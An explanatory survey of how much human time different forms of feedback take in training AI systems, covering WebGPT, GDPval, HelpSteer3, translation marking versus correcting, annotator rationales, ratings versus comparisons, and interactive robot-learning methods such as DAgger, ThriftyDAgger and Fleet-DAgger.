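
*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. For a demonstration, a contractor used a text-based browser to search, open pages and save extracts, then wrote an answer with references, which took about 15 minutes in total. Comparing two of the model's answers took about 10 minutes, so a demonstration took about 1.5 times as long as a comparison.

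The project collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons. At the average times, this comes to about 1,550 hours for the demonstrations and 3,590 for the comparisons, or 5,140 in total. Demonstrations made up 22 per cent of the items and 30 per cent of the hours. These totals may leave out some of the preparation. Prospective contractors went through a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers completed around 100 comparisons themselves for all the labellers to repeat as a check. Repeating all of them at 10 minutes each would have taken a labeller about 17 hours.

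A comparison took so long because contractors evaluated each answer in detail before comparing the two. They first checked that the question made sense. They then read one answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. After doing the same for the other answer, they compared the two on several qualities and gave a final rating.

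Only the final rating entered the training data, and the team merged "much better" with "better". The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. So much of the 3,590 hours may have gone into annotations that the system never learned from. Those hours still belong in the total, because the team designed the procedure to make the final ratings less noisy, and a contractor who has checked every claim may choose better than one who has skimmed both answers.

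The average of 10 minutes also combines two versions of the task. For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step in only 10 per cent of comparisons, and in the rest only the final rating was required. If the full version took 25 minutes (an invented figure), the remaining comparisons would have averaged a little over eight.

About 16,000 of the comparisons, which took about 2,670 hours, trained the final reward models. The other 5,500 or so, which took about 920 hours, were used only for evaluation. The division was not entirely clean, because the team had collected many comparisons to tune its settings and later reused them as training data to avoid wasting them.

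### Why the ratios differ

When comparisons did not share reading material, a demonstration took 1.6 times as long as a comparison in one project and 1.5 times as long in the other. The ratios were similar even though a WebGPT comparison took two and a half times as long as a single comparison of book summaries. The ratio was 3.6 only when several comparisons shared a passage.

With $r$, $a$ and $k$ as in the earlier accounting formula, and review time left out, the ratio is

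$$\frac{r + a_{\text{dem}}}{r/k + a_{\text{com}}}.$$

When each comparison needs its own reading ($k = 1$) and the material is very long, reading dominates both jobs and the ratio approaches 1. Labellers in the book project needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and more than one hour to summarise it. If comparing two summaries of the book took another half hour, a demonstration would take 13 hours and a comparison 12.5, so comparing would save almost nothing. With ten comparisons per reading, each would take 1.7 hours and the ratio would rise to 7.6. (The half hour is invented, and ten comparisons of whole-book summaries might tire anyone.)

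Sharing the reading across several outputs would have saved less time in WebGPT than in summarization. A labeler can read a passage once and judge every summary of it, but each WebGPT answer came with its own references, so a third answer would have added new sources to read. The formula also assumes that demonstrating and judging involve the same reading, but WebGPT's demonstrators had to find their sources, while its judges received them with the answers.

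Instructions also affected how long comparisons took relative to demonstrations. WebGPT's contractors had to mark every claim, which lengthened comparisons and brought the time they took closer to that of demonstrations. But Nakano and colleagues told contractors to judge only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim. If contractors had been asked to research independently whether each claim was true, judging an answer could have taken longer than writing one.

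### Judging longer outputs

Five more recent projects timed people's judgements but not the corresponding demonstrations. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 annotators compared paintings, and in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), annotators compared pieces of music. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, 21 people judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* ranked pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experienced engineers compared plans and code for testing AI agents. They could consult the agents' source code and records of their runs.

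| What people judged | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Two paintings | 21–28 seconds | Each annotator's median |
| Two pieces of music | 46 seconds | Mean playback time for both pieces |
| Chatbot responses | 56–57 seconds | Mean, leaving out pauses of more than 30 seconds |
| Two long answers | 7 minutes | Logged time, leaving out outliers |
| Two sets of plans and code | 68 minutes | Mean per case, with five judgements in each |

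The 10,000 comparisons reported in a paper could therefore have taken about 70 hours if they were of paintings, or more than 11,000 hours if they were of plans and code. Even counted separately, the five judgements in each software case averaged about 14 minutes each, more than thirty times as long as a comparison of paintings.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports times for both doing and judging long professional tasks. It is an OpenAI benchmark of work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents, from 44 occupations. The benchmark tests models and doesn't train them, but its graders did what preference labellers do: they read a request and its files, then ranked two or more finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to grade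 one. Judging was therefore 3.7 times as fast as doing, a larger advantage than in WebGPT.

The exact ratio is uncertain, although grading takes less time than completing the task on all of the paper's figures. The 404 minutes come from experts' own reports of how long their tasks took, which other experts reviewed and corrected, while monitoring software recorded the grading times. Elsewhere, the paper gives a mean completion time of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the ratio to 5.2. It also says the average comparison took "over an hour". The 109 minutes cover only the first time each expert graded a task, and later gradings may have been quicker because the expert already knew the request and its files.

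A project may need so many judgements that they take longer in total than the demonstrations. For its main results, the GDPval team collected three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output, which made nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model across the 220 tasks. At just one hour each, grading a single model took about 2,000 hours. Producing one human version of every task took about 1,480 hours, at 404 minutes each.

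Review time also limits how much time a team can save by having experts approve a model's drafts instead of writing demonstrations themselves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that if experts review every output, and review takes 27 per cent of the time they would have needed to do the work, the process can be at most 3.7 times as fast, even if the model writes instantly. The calculation uses GDPval's grading time in place of review time, which could overstate review time because GDPval's graders ranked several pieces of work rather than checking one.

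*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a training dataset of 40,476 comparisons of chatbot responses. Three to five annotators judged each comparison, making at least 121,000 individual judgements. They used a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified each choice in a sentence or two. They could also look up facts. The wider guidelines asked them to rate each response on five qualities and explain its helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words.

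The published lengths allow a rough estimate of reading time alone. A typical item had 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of 1,695 characters each, or about 1,000 English words. At 250 words a minute, reading each item once takes four minutes, or about 8,000 hours for 121,000 judgements. Rereading, looking up facts and writing justifications would add to this. Many of the conversations were in code or other languages, so the true figure could differ a lot, but an estimate based on 40,476 quick clicks would be far too low.

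### What time logs leave out

Researchers differ in how much idle time they remove from a log, so two projects with the same real effort could report quite different times. *PERSONAJUDGE* removed every pause of more than 30 seconds. *CMI-RewardBench* discarded only records of more than 500 seconds, so if an annotator left the music running for eight minutes, all of it would count. It also measured playback time, which excludes thinking after the music has stopped.

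The median time describes a typical item well, but a budget should be based on the mean or, better, the total. In *CMI-RewardBench*, listening time had a mean of 22.8 seconds per recording and a median of 13.5, because a minority of recordings took much longer than the rest. Multiplying the 8,046 valid records by the mean gives 51 hours of listening, while using the median gives 30, which understates the total by two fifths.

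People also get faster with practice, and the average time from a long project reflects more practice than a new project's labellers have had. Five contractors supplied about half of WebGPT's data, which at the average times would have taken each of them around 500 hours. The team also surveyed contractors about shortcuts they had found for working faster. A small study that pays 20 people for two hours each will probably record slower work. If practice speeds up writing demonstrations and judging comparisons by different amounts, the ratio between their times will also change.

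Both 2021 projects paid by the hour. Paying per item gives people a reason to hurry, and a time log alone doesn't show whether a quick judgement was efficient or careless. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with corrections. One group of annotators wrote feedback on chatbot responses, and another was supposed to edit the responses to follow it. In the early work, editors often ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. When the researchers inspected the disagreements, the feedback writers were right much more often. The researchers suspect that editors avoided finding serious problems because they would then have had to fix them. The poor edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, and deleting text is easier than writing it. In a time log, such an edit would look like an efficient correction, even though someone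 later had to redo the task.

Differences between people can be larger than differences between forms of feedback. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), annotators analysed the structure of sentences, either from scratch or starting from a computer's analysis. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average, but individual annotators needed anywhere from 50 to 200 minutes per task with the computer's help and from 130 to 280 without it. A project that timed only one person on each method could therefore have found a ratio of time without help to time with help anywhere from 0.65 to 5.6, depending on whom it chose.

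GDPval has this weakness because it recruited additional experts for grading. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares expert work with and without AI assistance, has it too, because different people supplied the two versions of each task. Some took longer with AI than others did without it. However, *Joules-to-GDP* divides the unaided experts' time into reading the request, using source files, doing the work and checking it. If a project recorded comparisons in the same way, a team could calculate, without rerunning the whole job, how much time it would save by showing three outputs per request.

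## User studies of corrections, error markings and language feedback

Production records let researchers compare forms of feedback only in the combinations that a project happened to use. In a user study, researchers can give comparable items to comparable people, vary only the form of feedback, and record effort through the interface. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents edit Word documents, has a good design for this, although it varied the instructions rather than the form of feedback. Nine people did 312 editing tasks under three kinds of instruction. The researchers divided both the people and the tasks into three groups and rotated them, so that each group of people worked under every kind of instruction but on different tasks each time. This prevented people from saving time by remembering a task, and kept a fast group from making one kind of instruction look easy.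 The researchers timed each task from when the person opened the document until they declared the edit complete.

Few studies of feedback are as careful. Some collect the forms of feedback in a fixed order, so participants have had more practice by the time they give the later ones. Others use different people for each form.

### Marking and correcting translations

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten native German speakers to help improve a system that translated English TED talks into German. Eight of the ten were studying translation or interpreting. Each person corrected 100 translated sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between correcting and marking for 100 more. Correcting took about five times as long as marking.

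| | Correcting | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence, inferred | about 52 seconds | about 10 seconds |
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Sentences left as they were | 0.3% | 26% |
| Agreement between people | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Agreement of people with their own earlier work | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The times in seconds follow from the fivefold ratio and an average difference of 42 seconds, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for the person, the talk and sentence length. Correcting also happened to take 42 more clicks and keystrokes. It needed 20 times as many actions per character but only five times as much time, because people have to read the sentence in both modes. A team that measured effort in clicks and keystrokes would overstate the saving fourfold. The paper's conclusion overstates it further, by putting the reduction in effort at "several orders of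 magnitude".

Sentence length affected the time taken more than the form of feedback did. Sentences of more than about 176 characters took six times as long as shorter ones, so the times in seconds apply only to material of similar length. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so practice may have widened the fivefold gap in favour of marking, though practice alone is unlikely to explain it.

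People spent some of their correction time on unnecessary changes. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked, although the translations in the two sets were of similar quality. One person replaced the German for "it was" with a wordier phrase that meant the same. Some real errors remained, such as the name of the software cadnano, which the system had turned into "Caboano". Marking also misses some errors, because people cannot highlight a missing word, and the interface gave them no way to show that words were in the wrong order. The true number of errors probably lies between the two counts.

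The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To compare marking with correcting, the team calculated the share of words in each sentence that a person had marked or changed. People were much less consistent when marking, even with themselves. The measure may explain part of this difference. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024), three professional translators marked the same 43 sentences. Alpha was 0.31 for the share of words marked but 0.47 for whether each individual word was wrong.

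When participants could choose between correcting and marking, they marked 62 per cent of the sentences. Yet six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though the fee was fixed and marking earned them more per hour. The rule they described most often was to correct a sentence when words were missing or out of order, and to mark it when single words were wrong. But on sentences that several of them had seen, their choices agreed no better than chance.

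### What the translation system learned

Kreutzer's team then trained the system on each kind of feedback. Corrected sentences served as demonstrations. With marked sentences, training made the unmarked words more probable and the marked words less probable. The team measured the results by translation edit rate (lower is better), which is the number of edits needed to turn the system's output into a reference translation, as a percentage of the reference's length.

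| Training data | Edit rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting system) | 58.6 |
| 1,035 corrected sentences | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections, about as much human time as all the markings | 57.9 |
| 1,042 marked sentences | 57.4 |
| Sentences with randomly placed marks | 58.1 |

On this measure, one marking replaced about one correction, but a correction took about five times as long, so marking was the better use of time. For equal human time, markings lowered the edit rate by 1.2 points and corrections lowered it by 0.7.

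Training with random marks took no human time and still improved the system by 0.5 points, presumably because training on its own translations of the talks helped it adapt to them. For equal human time, real markings improved the system by 0.7 points more than random marks did, and corrections by 0.2 points more. Marking therefore keeps its advantage over correcting, but human judgement accounts for only a little over half of the improvement from marked sentences. The positions of the marks also mattered little, since the edit rate rose only to 57.6 when the team replaced the marks with a single score per sentence.

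Scoring against reference translations may also understate the benefit of corrections, because a system that learns from over-edited sentences drifts away from the reference wording without getting worse. Three bilingual judges rated 120 translations from each system. They preferred the system trained on all the corrections to the starting system in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for the one trained on markings. The difference is small for a sample of this size, but it favours corrections, whereas the reference-based scores favoured markings.

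Kreutzer and colleagues estimate that marking becomes the more efficient choice after about 20,000 seconds (5.5 hours) of annotation. This is hard to reconcile with the times per sentence, because at ten seconds each, all 1,042 markings would have taken only three hours.

The value of a marking also depends on what the model can already do. Berger and colleagues gave a language model the marked translation, along with similar examples, and asked it to repair the translation. Llama 13B, a small model from 2023, changed 15 per cent of the marked words when the prompt included the marks and 7 per cent when it didn't. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the share of correct repairs rose from 32 to 67 per cent with the marks. GPT-3.5 changed 78 per cent of the marked words with the marks and 77 per cent without them. It would therefore have changed most of the same words without a translator's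 marks, although the marks did make it leave more of the other words alone.

### Marking passages while choosing between answers

In translation, marking errors is an alternative to correcting them, but a chatbot developer can add marking to a comparison, since the annotator has to read both answers anyway. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* measured the extra time. Annotators read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. They took 419 seconds when they only chose the better answer, and 455 seconds, or 9 per cent more, when they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each.

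The full procedure yields many more training pairs because a language model rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version counts as better than the one before it. With 4.7 disliked passages per answer, two answers give 9.4 pairs, and the annotator's choice between them adds one more, for a total of 10.4. That is 44 seconds per pair, which the paper describes as more than nine times faster.

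This figure gives equal weight to very different pairs. A person made only one of the 10.4 choices, and nobody checked that each rewrite was an improvement. The other pairs also overlap, because neighbouring versions of an answer share most of their text. The researchers caution against simply counting pairs, and their training results show why. They scored each model by Elo, a rating based on how often people preferred its answers to those of the other models.

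| Training pairs | Number | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| A sample of the single-step rewrites | 277 | 1620 |
| All single-step rewrites | 1,303 | 1634 |

Using almost five times as many pairs raised the score by only 14 points, which was not statistically significant. Replacing plain choices with rewrites raised it by about 150 points at the same number of pairs. The extra 36 seconds seem to have been worthwhile because they produced a better kind of pair rather than more pairs. Counting each answer as one pair, however many passages the model rewrote, would reduce the saving per pair from ninefold to 1.8-fold.

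Even the saving of 1.8 is an accounting figure, not a substitution rate. To find that rate, the researchers would have had to train models on increasingly large sets of plain choices until one matched the results from rewrites. The human evidence is also limited, with only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between plain choices and the best model runs from 4 to 247 points. An automated judge found a similar ranking with a clearer gap.

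The 9 per cent figure looks too low for the work involved. Annotators highlighted about ten passages per pair of answers and ticked almost four reasons for each, so the figure implies 3.5 seconds per passage. As a rough comparison, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) adds up standard times for small actions, such as moving a hand to the mouse, and estimates that attaching a comment to a range of code lines takes about five seconds once the reviewer has found the flaw. At that speed, ten highlights would take 50 seconds, not counting the time to tick reasons. Perhaps annotators who marked passages as they read could choose between the answers more quickly. The way the researchers removed unusually long times may also have shortened one average more than the other.

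All four annotators worked on a shared set of 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.47) but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark. The researchers point out that an unmarked passage wasn't necessarily approved, since annotators didn't have to mark every fault. That is a fair defence of using the data for training, but it also means that a project can't easily use a second annotator to check whether the first was careful.

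### Giving reasons for a label

The idea of collecting reasons along with labels is much older than chatbots. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had people label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that supported the label. The four annotators took 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long with highlighting as without. These times don't support the text-span researchers, who cite the study as evidence that making reasons explicit adds little burden. Labelling a review without highlighting took only half a minute to two minutes, so highlighting 5 to 11 phrases added a lot in relative terms.

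The highlights were still worth the time for most of these annotators. The researchers deleted each highlighted phrase and trained the classifier to be less sure about the review without it. With 1,600 labelled reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 plain ones, and they gave 89.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.5 per cent for the plain ones. Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews gave 89.2 per cent in three quarters of the time. For the annotator who took 4.5 times as long with highlighting, though, highlighting all 800 would take as long as labelling 3,600 reviews without highlights, more than the whole collection contained.

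In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) asked annotators for a sentence of explanation instead. In one task, annotators decided whether a news sentence suggested that two people were married. An annotator might answer yes and explain that the words "her husband" came shortly before the second name. A program turned each explanation into a rule and applied it to thousands of unlabelled sentences, and a classifier learned from the resulting labels.

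The classifier for married couples did better with 30 explanations than with 3,000 plain labels, but worse than with 10,000. In a task about proteins, 30 explanations were worth slightly more than 150 labels. The paper describes this as training 5 to 100 times faster, but those factors are ratios of the number of labels to the number of explanations. Collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels, so the saving in time was about half as large, roughly 2.5-fold for proteins and more than 50-fold for married couples.

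Neither figure includes the preparation. The researchers collected 500 explanations for the task about couples to help them design the rules that interpret explanations. They also used 2,796 labelled sentences from the same task to tune the settings of every method. A new project that needed a similar set of labels for tuning would spend far more time labelling sentences than writing 30 explanations.

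### Comments on whole outputs

Explaining a yes-or-no label takes a sentence, but a useful comment on a summary or a chatbot's answer may have to cover several faults. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to choose the better of two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a comment on a summary and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary.

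A comment therefore took three times as long as a choice and only 7 per cent less time than a demonstration. Reading explains little of the time spent on a comment. A person who chooses between two summaries has to read both, so reading one summary and its source should take less than 61.5 seconds. That leaves at least two minutes for working out what was wrong and writing it down. Annotators reported that 92 per cent of the comments covered every important shortcoming, and someone who has identified everything wrong with a short summary has already done most of the work of writing a better one.

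Shorter comments take less time. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators judged feedback on stories and added a comment of their own, or "n/a" if they saw no problem. The comments averaged 57 characters, or about ten words, and the median time for the whole task was 82 seconds. "Language feedback" can therefore mean anything from a ten-word remark to a full critique, so an effort ratio for it means little without the length of the comments.

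In *PERSONAJUDGE*, evaluators took about 57 seconds to choose between two chatbot responses or call them equal. After they had finished judging, they watched a replay of their own session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, assessed the responses and reached a decision. This took 309 seconds per item when they had judged which response was less harmful, and 275 seconds when they had judged which was more helpful. For all 4,200 judgements, that comes to about 66 hours of judging and 340 hours of explaining.

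The researchers then showed language models a few examples of one evaluator's judgements and had them predict that person's other choices. Spoken explanations raised average accuracy from 48.9 to 50.5 per cent for harmlessness and from 50.1 to 53.7 per cent for helpfulness. Logging mouse movements, clicks and scrolling during the judging took no extra time, but adding these logs to the examples made the predictions worse.

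One explained judgement takes about as long as six plain ones, and whether evaluators should spend that time on more judgements instead depends on how many a project already has. Going from one example to four improved accuracy by 5.6 points for harmlessness and 2.8 for helpfulness, so a project with very few judgements should probably collect more of them first. Going from four to eight added almost nothing. Beyond four examples, explanations may provide something that more judgements do not, at least for models that learn only from examples in a prompt. The benefit is still modest. On average, the predictions did not significantly beat always guessing a person's most common answer, which requires no explanations.

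Explaining took five times as long partly because evaluators had to return to each item and follow a replay, while the annotators who highlighted passages did so during their first reading. Speaking probably kept the time down. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), eight experienced annotators described images in detail. Those who spoke took 117 seconds per image, compared with 199 for those who typed, and mentioned more details. If the same ratio applied to explanations of judgements, typing each one would take about eight minutes.

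Having different people comment on and edit a response increases the total reading. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators comment on each HelpSteer3 response before an editor saw it, so each correction required at least four people to read the response.

### Ratings and comparisons

Rating a single output seems to take the least effort of any kind of feedback, and a developer can turn any two ratings into a comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether these comparisons match the ones people make directly. One group of 13 crowd workers rated single chatbot responses from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. The ratings and the direct comparisons gave different results for 59 per cent of the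 pairs.

Most of these differences involve ties. In 45 per cent of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners in only 14 per cent. Agreement is still weak, because the methods matched in 41 per cent of pairs and would have matched in 33 per cent by chance, given how often each method gave each answer. When both gave a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

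Some of this is ordinary disagreement between judges, because different people did the rating and the comparing. Within the comparison group, a fourth person matched the combined answer of the other three only 63 per cent of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". The form of the question probably also had an effect. In one example, people who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

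The form of feedback used for evaluation also affected which trained system appeared better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A study's finding that one form of feedback is more efficient may therefore depend on using that same form for evaluation.

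Ratings do not clearly save time either. Bansal and colleagues spent $1,000 on 6,000 human judgements at $18 an hour, or at most 33 seconds each, but they did not time ratings and comparisons separately. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people did both tasks. Rating how well a caption fitted an image took about ten seconds, and comparing was not significantly faster. A comparison involves roughly twice as much reading, so deciding probably took less time than it did for a rating.

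### Time and reliability

The cost of a richer form of feedback varies widely across these experiments, mostly with how much new work it requires after the reading.

| Study | Simpler form | Richer form | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Choice | Choice with marked passages | 1.1 |
| Zaidan and colleagues | Label | Label with highlighted phrases | 1.6–4.5 |
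| Hancock and colleagues | Label | Label with a one-sentence explanation | 2 |
| *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* | Choice | Full written comment | 3 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Marking | Correction | 5 |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Choice | Choice, then a spoken explanation | 6 |

Pointing at evidence and giving a brief reason take little extra effort because people have already found the reason while deciding. Repairs and full critiques require further thought. The advantage of the quicker forms depends on people reading the text, which those forms make it easy to skip. When someone marks nothing in a sentence, the data file doesn't show whether they found no errors or didn't look.

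*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) found signs of such skipping. Annotators wrote questions, checked the passages that a search system retrieved and edited a model's answers. All of them were instructed to read every passage. Internal annotators complained about the time this work took, and one said there was "way too much reading and re-reading". External annotators did not complain about this, but they read fewer passages per turn. Comparing only working times would have made the external group look more efficient.

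A project can spend some of the time that a cheap form saves on repeating it. In the translation study, five people could mark a sentence in the time one person took to correct it. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates how reliable an average of $k$ people's judgements is when a single person's reliability is $\rho$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Agreement between markers was 0.20, so the average of five markers' scores has an estimated reliability of 0.56, about the same as the 0.54 for a single correction. This estimate treats Krippendorff's alpha as a measure of one person's reliability and assumes that the five markers make independent mistakes. It covers only how bad a sentence is, not which words are wrong. On these figures, an hour of marking and an hour of correcting provide about equally reliable scores for the same number of sentences. A developer can instead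 use the hour of marking to cover five times as many sentences with less reliable scores, which is how Kreutzer's team matched the corrections with a fifth of the human time.

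## Human time in robot learning and simulated control

A robot keeps moving while its teacher decides whether to step in. Someone teaching a robot arm to stack cubes may steer the arm, watch it work, take over when it is about to drop a cube, put the cubes back, or wait for the next attempt to begin. The training data mainly contain the steering, so counting recorded actions or episodes (complete attempts at the task) can leave out much of the work.

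| Part of the work | What the person does | What the recording holds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration time | Steers the robot through the task from the start | All of it |
| Intervention time | Steers after taking over from the robot | The steering, but not always the preparation for it |
| Monitoring time | Watches the robot, ready to take over | The robot's actions, if the project keeps them |
| Reset time | Puts the objects and the robot back in place | Nothing |
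| Switches of attention | Leaves other work, finds out what the robot is doing, and later returns | At most, the number of switches |

When one person stays with one robot for a whole session, the total human time is the length of the session, including any waiting. The separate parts of that time matter when the person could use some of it for something else, such as helping a second robot.

Monitoring can account for most of the extra time a correction takes compared with a demonstration. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), people taught three manipulation tasks in virtual reality. Corrections took 17 to 21 seconds per trajectory when people watched whole runs to find the point of failure, and 10 to 13 seconds when the system showed them only two-second snippets in which it was uncertain. Demonstrations from a clean start were 0.7 to 2.3 seconds faster than corrections from snippets, and took about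 half as long as corrections with full monitoring.

### From labelling states to answering requests

A robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, can imitate demonstrations closely and still fail. A small error takes the robot to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where the policy has nothing to imitate, and more errors follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

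1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. The policy runs and reaches states of its own.
3. For each of these states, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The system adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains the policy, and the next round begins.

In practice, DAgger often switches control at random between the expert and the policy, so when a driver labels states by steering, the car responds only some of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that drivers perceive this as lag and give worse labels. In their human-gated version, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The system records labels only during these takeovers.

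Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car weaving between stationary cars. All the methods started from 10,000 action labels and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. At equal numbers of labels, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further demonstrations. But a driver who demonstrates produces labels continuously, while an HG-DAgger driver also spends time watching. If the person is in control for a share $p$ of the time, each minute of recorded correction comes with

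$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

minutes of monitoring. That is 4 minutes when the person drives 20 per cent of the time and 19 minutes when they drive 5 per cent. The better the policy gets, the more watching each label takes. In the last round of the experiment, the policy needed so little help that the team collected fewer labels than planned.

Feedback that a system requests tends to be quicker and easier to give than feedback for which people have to spot the opportunity themselves, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Robot-gated methods therefore let the system decide when to call someone. This removes the monitoring but adds interruptions, and Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include these in a measure of the supervisor's burden:

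$$B = L\,C + D.$$

The burden on the person is $CL + D$, where $C$ is the number of switches between robot and human control in either direction, $L$ is the time each switch takes, and $D$ is the number of actions the person performs, each of which takes one unit of time. Ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of $20L + 20$ units, while two takeovers of ten actions each give $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40, although the person performs 20 actions either way.

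LazyDAgger lengthens takeovers by setting a stricter condition for returning control than for requesting help. On three simulated movement tasks, it made 60 per cent fewer switches than SafeDAgger, the method it builds on. In a simulated task of smoothing fabric, it also made fewer switches but required more human actions, so whether it saves time depends on $L$. The two methods impose the same burden when

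$$L^* = \frac{D_{\text{Lazy}} - D_{\text{Safe}}}{C_{\text{Safe}} - C_{\text{Lazy}}},$$

and LazyDAgger is better for any longer delay. A person at a keyboard who is already watching the screen may be below this threshold, while someone who has to walk across a warehouse is probably above it.

A later method, *ThriftyDAgger*, requests human help when a state is unlike those in the training data or when the system estimates a high risk of failure. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) tested it on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. A person gave the corrections through a keyboard.

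| Method | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Robot actions per episode | Success afterwards without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 97.1 | 57% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 102.1 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger required more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger. But an HG-DAgger supervisor also had to watch the robot's 97 actions, for a total of about 117 time steps per episode. A ThriftyDAgger supervisor was busy for 43.6 steps plus 0.88 interruptions. The totals are equal if each interruption, including the return to other work, takes 84 steps. If interruptions are shorter, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the person's time and still trains the better policy. These training figures cover only successful episodes, so the total over a whole project could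 differ.

Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a memory card game until a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no time for the game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with 179 human actions under ThriftyDAgger, and 5.1 tasks with 198 human actions under HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger yielded twice as many completed tasks per human action. The ratio rises to 3.5 if all 350 steps of the HG-DAgger session count as work and interruptions take no extra time. Participants also found an average of 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 18 with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them almost three times as often. On the NASA-TLX, they reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger.

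### Return on human effort

A company with a hundred robots and ten supervisors has to decide which robots get help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, score such decisions by the return on human effort (ROHE):

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t}{1+\sum_{t=0}^{T} h_t}\right].$$

$M$ is the number of people, $N$ is the number of robots, $R_t$ is the reward that all the robots earn at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the number of people helping a robot at that step. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and the team measured human time in hundreds of steps.

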